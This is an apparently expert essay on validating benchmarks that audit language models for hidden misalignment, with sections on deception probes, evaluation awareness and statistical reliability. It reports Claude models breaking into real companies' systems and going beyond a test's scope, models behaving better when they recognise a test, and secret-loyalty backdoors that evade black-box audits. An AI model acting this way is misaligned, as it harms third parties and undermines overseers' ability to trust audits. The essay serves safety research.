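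*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the training data or the choice of layer. Using the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised ROC-AUC by only 0.032, while choosing a separate probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. Part of the larger gain must be luck, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of it is achievable when the kind of deception is known in advance. An auditor looking for unknown misbehaviour would not know which kind to expect.

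Language models may have no single internal signal of deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. The program need not have an internal feature for discovered attacks, because each one can emerge separately from its search for good moves. If deception in language models is similar, there would be no reason to expect a probe trained on one set of examples to work on another.

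Low scores can also have more than one explanation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses two reports of truth probes that scored below chance, at 0.376 after a kind of reinforcement learning and 0.374 on deception prompted by instructions. The paper suggests that the probes may have learned to detect the answer the prompt calls for instead of the true answer, in which case the scores don't show that the model stopped representing the truth in a form a probe could read. Researchers usually train such probes on examples where the model complies with a request for the truth, so the true answer is always also the answer the prompt calls for. The labels are therefore the same for both, and the training data don't determine which one the probe learns.

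When a prompt calls for a false answer, the label for truth is the opposite of the label for the prescribed answer. A probe's ROC-AUC for detecting the prescribed answer is therefore 1 minus its ROC-AUC for detecting truth, so a probe that scores 0.376 on truth scores 0.624 on the prescribed answer. In one comparison, two probes both scored perfectly on ordinary held-out examples, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on test prompts that differed from their counterparts by a single word. A benchmark with only the ordinary examples would have given them equal scores.

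*Telling FIBS* (October 2026) is more optimistic, reporting that probes can effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. The second finding is relevant to one of Smith and colleagues' concerns, that a probe might detect only deceptive language. The paper's simplest probe uses a separate linear classifier at each of six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the network's depth.

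### Interpretability in audits of production models

Google DeepMind held up Anthropic's 2025 steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. Anthropic's researchers identified directions in the model's activations associated with recognising a test, then suppressed these directions and repeated some of the behavioural tests. In some cases the model behaved worse, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test.

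The main alternative explanation for the worse behaviour is that steering makes any model less reliable. Comparing the result with steering along random directions of the same size can help rule that out. Even a well-controlled result shows only what happens when researchers suppress the signals they have found that the model recognises a test. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment without access to the model's internals.

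For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connected the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

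Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% is not very worrying if Mythos 5.2 would have behaved in nearly the same way without recognising the tests, but if it would have behaved much worse, the audits are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Steering experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 are one way to measure this effect.

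There are also no known answers to check the tools' percentages against. The same pipeline could be run on conversations with ordinary users, where a high score would usually be a false alarm. Comparing the models assumes that the tools work equally well on each. A rise from 36% to 43% could mean that Mythos 5.2 recognises more tests or that its activations are easier to interpret.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, carried out the outside check on Mythos 5.2 before release, but its published summary concerns how well the model can do AI research. METR had ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The summary therefore does not independently confirm the findings about evaluation awareness.

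### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

In 2026, several Claude models misbehaved in ways that nobody had planned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access.

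Anthropic found all four cases by searching records of what the models did. AI agents found three of them in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling material for METR, the company discovered that this search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and these contained the fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

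Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines another case, which the UK government's AI Security Institute discovered in a test that required Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported the behaviour first and published its own investigation alongside Anthropic's, so the misbehaviour has much better independent support than any of the interpretability findings above.

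Cases like these could begin to supply the real flaws that trojan benchmarks lack. Researchers could give auditors a model from before the discovery, tell them nothing about the incidents, and see which tools help them predict that it will behave recklessly outside a simulation. But the sample would be biased, because people found these flaws by looking at behaviour, and interpretability is most needed for flaws that behaviour does not reveal. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so predicting them successfully would be weak evidence that a tool can detect deceptive alignment.

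Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and gave the incidents as the reason. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low.

### METR's review of the risk assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because the company's alignment assessment would probably have revealed it. The report separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the category that most resembles a trojan, and rates the expected harm from unknown cases as low. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find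 and more harmful than the company expects.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

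The review did not independently test Anthropic's tools. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had somewhat more evidence for an earlier review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) used its own measurements of the model's capabilities and some preliminary results from unreleased evaluations, along with non-public evidence from Anthropic.

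Their doubt about detection concerns the miss rate, which researchers can measure for planted behaviours but not for misalignment that nobody planted. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a related complaint about alignment benchmarks in general, that outsiders can hardly tell whether training made models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

Developers also cannot rely for long on METR's main reason for accepting the low rating, which was the model's limited capabilities. Such limits make a model less dangerous whether or not anyone can read its intentions, but each new generation is more capable, so the assessment has to depend more on the methods METR doubted.

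## How to validate a proxy benchmark

METR had to judge Anthropic's methods mostly from a written report, because nobody had measured how often those methods miss misalignment that wasn't deliberately planted. Benchmark developers can supply some of this missing evidence themselves with checks that educational testers have long used. Researchers have recently applied these checks to safety benchmarks for language models. Most of the checks also apply to interpretability, where they form a seven-step procedure.

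| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| State the claim | Nothing yet, but fix the acceptable error rates |
| Check the judge | Wrong acceptances and rejections, compared with human marking |
| Vary the behaviours, training recipes and base models | How much each changes the differences between methods |
| Add clean models | The false-alarm rate |
| Compare with other benchmarks | The rank correlation and its margin of error |
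| Compare with an outside outcome | Success on flaws nobody planted |
| Set a retirement rule | The gap between public and withheld models, and the lead over simple baselines |

### State the claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that accurately solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its accuracy is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. A conclusion needs stronger supporting evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

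Before seeing any results, researchers should write down who will use the interpretability tool, on which models, to find what kind of flaw, and how many misses and false alarms would be acceptable for the decision they need to make. Careful counting can establish the narrow claim that an agent names more of AuditBench's planted behaviours with the tool than with a rival tool. The broader claim that the tool would reveal a dangerous behaviour in a developer's next model needs evidence from all the other validation steps. If the evidence is too weak for the broad claim, it may still support a narrower one, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out.

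Registering the plan publicly lets readers see later changes and judge whether they were justified. Gringras (2026) registered the plan for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of whether models' safety scores change when the models run inside a larger software system. Gringras later realised that the registered questions about sycophancy did not test a safety property, so added new ones in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control.

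### Check the judge

When a language model judges whether a report has identified the planted behaviour, people who have not seen the model's verdicts should grade a random sample of the same reports. Researchers should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because a lenient judge and a strict one can agree with people equally often.

Rerunning the same judge is a much weaker check. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three language models, each using four wordings of the same instructions. Agreement between repeated runs of one model with one wording was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when Kishore counted disagreements between models and wordings as error. Running one combination five times raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models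 and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

Judges can also agree because they share a bias. Kishore gave the simulated models a preference for longer texts. Their average ratings still correlated at 0.88 with human ratings and met the usual standards for agreement. The bias appeared only when Kishore tested whether the gap between model and human ratings grew with text length. A judge of audits might similarly favour long, detailed reports, and the same test would reveal it.

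Researchers who score saliency maps usually have no correct answers to check their scoring methods against. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) instead test how the scores respond to changes in an image or a network's weights. Their framework, MetaQuantus, first makes a change too small to alter the network's prediction and checks that the scores stay similar. It then makes a change large enough to alter the prediction and checks that the scores respond. The result is the average of four numbers from 0 to 1, two for each size of change. One comes from a statistical test that compares the scores before and after the change, and the other measures how often the rankings behave as expected.

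Ten scoring methods averaged between 0.48 and 0.70 on ImageNet. One of them, Complexity, ranked the explanation methods identically after every small change. But after a large change, it gave the disrupted explanation a worse score only 12% to 23% of the time, so its consistency was little evidence of its validity.

The averages understate how good the best methods are. If a small change has no systematic effect on the scores, the p-values from the statistical test should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Even an excellent scoring method would therefore get about 0.5 on that part, so the finding that no method reached a perfect 1 is little evidence that the methods are flawed. Most of the ImageNet results on that part were close to 0.5.

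Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their framework tests whether a scoring method is reliable, not whether it measures the right thing. A planted-flaw benchmark can test both without a new audit, because researchers know which flaw was planted. They can reword a correct report, which should not change the judge's verdict, and then replace the flaw it names with a different one, which should reverse the verdict.

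### Count the independent cases

Safety benchmarks typically report a single figure with no confidence interval, according to Yu and colleagues. When researchers do calculate one, they can easily make it too narrow. AuditBench's agent used each tool 896 times, 16 times on each of 56 models. If the runs were independent, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. But a model that is hard to audit once is usually hard to audit again, and models with the same behaviour tend to be similarly hard to audit, so the true standard error is probably larger.

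If n models come in groups of m, the effective number of independent models is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in the models' success rates that lies between groups. AuditBench has 14 groups of four, one group for each behaviour. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 56/2.5, or about 22. It would be 56 if ρ were 0, and 14 if ρ were 1. Rerunning the audits makes each model's success rate more precise, but there are still only about 22 independent models however often the agent audits them. If success rates have a standard deviation of 35 points across models, the standard error is 35/√22.4, or 7.4 points, more than four times the naive figure.

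Comparing two tools on the same models removes some of this error, because a hard behaviour lowers both scores. For each of the 14 behaviours, a cautious analyst would average the difference between the tools' scores over the four models with that behaviour, and treat the 14 averages as the data.

This calculation applies to new behaviours planted with the same four training recipes. For a claim about new recipes, the sample size is four, and for a claim about new base models it is one, because AuditBench's main results use a single base model.

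### Separate the sources of variation

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with several sources of error at once. It splits the variation in scores between the thing being measured, here the method, and the conditions of measurement, such as the behaviour, the recipe and the judge. A condition can change the ranking of methods only if it interacts with them, favouring some over others.

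In *AuditBench*, whether a tool helped depended on the behaviour the agent was looking for. Giving the agent summaries from Petri, the automated probing system, raised its success at finding excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but lowered its success at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 runs to 37. A benchmark with only one of these behaviours would give a misleading picture of Petri's usefulness.

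In this invented example, three tools each try to find four behaviours. All the models share a training recipe, and one judge marks every report. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Tool | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 | Behaviour 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 55 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 45 | 35 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

The average score on behaviour 1 is 70, which is 20 points above the overall average of 50. Tool A averages 60, so its expected score on behaviour 1 is 80. It scores 90, which leaves 10 points unexplained. The squares of all twelve leftovers add up to 450. Dividing by the (3 − 1)(4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom gives a leftover variance of 75.

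The tools' averages have a variance of 100. Each average covers four behaviours, so chance contributes a quarter of the leftover variance, or 18.75, to that figure. The other 81.25 comes from real differences between the tools. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from these real differences, 81.25/100 = 0.81, which is just above the conventional standard of 0.8.

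But the 0.81 applies only to this recipe and this judge. Suppose the researchers repeat the experiment with several of each. They find that only 41.25 of the 81.25 reflects lasting differences between tools, while 30 comes from tools suiting particular recipes and 10 from tools suiting particular judges. The leftover 75 splits into 45 from tools suiting particular behaviours and 30 of other noise. With b behaviours, r recipes and j judges, the error variance is then

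E = 45/b + 30/r + 10/j + 30/(b × r × j),

and the coefficient is 41.25/(41.25 + E). The last column of the next table shows roughly how far apart two tools must score for the difference to be significant, which is 1.96√(2E).

| Behaviours | Recipes | Judges | Coefficient | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 21 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.57 | 15 |
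| 14 | 4 | 1 | 0.66 | 13 |
| 14 | 4 | 3 | 0.74 | 10 |
| 14 | 8 | 3 | 0.80 | 9 |

The original experiment's coefficient is therefore 0.41 for new recipes and judges, about half its apparent value. With one recipe and one judge, even an unlimited number of behaviours could not raise it above 0.51. Adding recipes raises the coefficient more here than adding planted behaviours, although planted behaviours are the easiest way to enlarge a benchmark.

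*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found a ceiling of this kind in tests of chatbots. When a single judge rated answers from 0 to 5, adding questions could never raise the reliability of MT-Bench, one of four question sets, to 0.8, but using five judges could. Asking the judge which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, but answers won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. A judge could compare two tools' audit reports the same way, seeing each pair in both orders. That would rank the tools but not show whether either report was correct.

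Reliability estimates are imprecise when few systems are compared. Gringras calculated a coefficient of 0.25 for an overall safety score that combines four benchmarks, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88 because there were only five models. Anand prefers to report the detectable difference, which does not depend on the real variance between systems, the hardest part to estimate. Reporting the detectable difference also makes sense for interpretability, where a benchmark seldom compares more than a dozen or so methods.

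A lack of significant differences between recipes is not enough to show that results hold across them, because the sample may simply have been too small. Researchers can instead decide in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the real one is smaller. Gringras set this margin at 2 percentage points. Having several AI agents work together changed measured safety by an average of 0.8 points, within the margin. But it lowered safety by 7.6 points on one benchmark and raised it by 4.1 on another, so researchers should check each recipe or behaviour as well as the average.

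### Add clean models

A scoring rule that gives too little weight to false alarms can reward a useless method. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this problem when they audited four benchmarks of AI agents' safety. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records caught). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

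F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

This score is higher than those of 5 of the 21 models tested, all of which had some ability to tell the records apart. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records it labels correctly, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Interpretability researchers can run the same check by submitting an answer that ignores the model, like the fixed list of guesses that would score 71% on AuditBench. They should also add clean models and report misses and false alarms separately. The clean models need the same kind of fine-tuning as the flawed ones, but on harmless data. Otherwise, a tool could identify the flawed models just from traces of fine-tuning. Even if a tool raises no false alarms on 56 clean models, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5% at 95% confidence, and higher if the models resemble one another.

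Clean models would also help when an agent reports a quirk that the base model already had, a problem *AuditBench* lists among its limitations. If the clean models have the same quirk, the judge can exclude it instead of counting it as a false alarm.

### Compare with other benchmarks

If two benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank methods in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this using d, the difference between a method's two ranks. For nine methods, as in Casper and colleagues' survey, it is

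1 − 6Σd² / (9 × (9² − 1)) = 1 − Σd²/120.

Two unrelated rankings of nine methods have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about one time in six. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the correlation must reach 0.70, which requires the squared rank differences to add up to no more than 36. At 0.70, the 95% interval for the true correlation is about 0.07 to 0.93. To be confident that the true correlation is above 0.5, researchers would need to observe about 0.87. These thresholds assume nine distinct methods, but four of Casper and colleagues' nine were versions of feature visualisation.

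Wang, Han and colleagues found that correlations between benchmarks can be misleading when they are based on only a few models. Across 18 models, the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of only +0.02 with safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. In their first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

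Disagreement between benchmarks is more useful when researchers can find its cause. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the prompts and scoring procedures of five benchmarks for harmful answers and tested 13 models on all 25 combinations. Changing the scoring changed the share of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did (typical standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099), though only in 8 of the 13 models. One benchmark's scoring procedure classified 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, while another's classified about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine ranks.

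This method suits audits well because re-marking a saved report takes little effort. For instance, a judge that requires reports to identify the exact behaviour could re-mark AuditBench's reports to check whether the same tools still perform best.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also applied Campbell and Fiske's test by checking whether scores for the same kind of harm correlated more strongly across benchmarks than scores for different kinds of harm did within a single benchmark. Fraud narrowly passed, with an average correlation of 0.84 across benchmarks and 0.81 within them, and privacy clearly failed, with 0.29 across and 0.69 within. Applied to kinds of hidden behaviour instead of harm, the test could show whether benchmarks give consistent results about which tools reveal flattery but not about which reveal disloyalty.

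### Compare with an outside outcome

The agent-safety audit by Wang, Han and colleagues also compared its benchmarks with outside results. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found that AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with safety on a separate jailbreak test. The interval around this correlation ran from 0.17 to 0.97. They calculated it by resampling whole companies instead of single models, because models from the same company tend to resemble one another. Both tests measure models' willingness to help with harmful requests, so the researchers treat the result as agreement between similar tests, not as evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

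An interpretability study would need a similar adjustment for the agent's own questioning. Researchers should test whether a tool's benchmark score predicts real success better than the agent's black-box score does. They would resample by base model rather than by company.

Validation should compare a proxy benchmark's scores with how well the same interpretability methods predict flaws that nobody planted and that people discovered without those methods, such as the 2026 security incidents. Flaws planted by a rival team are easier to obtain, but using them only compares one benchmark with another.

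### Set a retirement rule

The developers of a popular benchmark have little reason to declare it obsolete, so they should set the conditions for retiring it before they publish it. They might retire it when a simple baseline scores within a few points of the best tool, or when nearly every tool scores close to the maximum. Another condition could be a growing gap between scores on the public models and scores on a withheld set like TrojAI's. Publication also puts the list of planted behaviours on the internet, so later investigator agents may learn it in training.

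The judge may become outdated before the models do. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend recalibrating judges regularly, because models now give more hedged and partial answers than some judges were designed to mark. A new human-marked sample each year would show whether the judge's error rates were still acceptable, and a new judge could then re-mark the old reports.

### A claim about hidden loyalties

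Suppose a company claims that its tool finds hidden loyalties in frontier models. A testable version of this claim might be that an agent using the tool, told nothing about whom a model might serve, names the beneficiary in at least 80% of models that have a hidden loyalty and wrongly flags at most 5% of models that don't.

The models that Lamerton and Roger (2026) built for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* could serve as a starting point. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme harmful actions that favour a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Auditors with black-box access could hardly distinguish these models from ordinary ones unless they knew who the politician was, and detection was still low when they did, so a white-box tool has plenty of room to do better. Monitoring the training data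 did identify poisoned examples, even when they made up about 3% of it, so a developer with its own training data should also compare the tool with that method.

The judge should reject "the model is politically biased" and require the politician's name. The company must also decide in advance whether a correct report has to include the circumstances in which the bias appears. Some of the clean models should mention the same politicians often without favouring them. Otherwise, a tool that only detects a familiar name would pass.

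Twelve beneficiaries and four recipes would make 48 disloyal models, equivalent to about 19 independent ones if the intraclass correlation among models with the same beneficiary is 0.5. Repeating all 48 in a second base model would double the cost but raise the equivalent number of independent models only to about 21. Doubling the number of beneficiaries instead would raise it to about 38. The company would still need a second base model, because its claim covers more than one.

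*AuditBench* includes a behaviour called Secret Loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, which could provide a second ranking of tools. But the benchmark's developers tuned their own tools on models with this behaviour, so it is not a held-out test of those tools.

The outside comparison is probably impossible for now because it would require several confirmed cases of real hidden loyalties. If every other result were good, the company could say that its tool identifies beneficiaries in fine-tuned models of the sizes tested, and give the error rates, but it could not say that a frontier model has no hidden loyalty just because the tool finds none.

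### What can wait

Testing constant answers, trying other judges and correcting the standard errors require only records of audits that researchers have already run. Adding clean models takes more work, since one for each of AuditBench's 56 models would double its 11,648 audits. The outside comparison is by far the hardest check because it needs about 20 methods and a supply of real flaws, and it could take years.

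Developers will keep releasing models while proxy benchmarks are being validated, and they still have to choose interpretability methods. The best argument for using imperfect benchmarks is that developers would otherwise usually rely on a few impressive examples, which have no measured error rate. But a precise-looking score can give false confidence, and by Goodhart's law it becomes a less reliable proxy when researchers optimize for it.

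How much validation a benchmark needs depends on what happens if its score is wrong. A team using it to choose between two tools would lose some months of work by developing the worse one, so a benchmark that has passed the easy checks is probably good enough. A developer that skips other safety tests because of a clean audit could release a dangerous model, so it should wait for the outside comparison before skipping them.

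Developers can start collecting evidence for that comparison now with little extra work. They already audit models before release, so they could also record each tool's results, including results that found no problem, in a log that nobody can edit. When someone later discovers a flaw by other means, developers could check the log to see which tools had given a warning.
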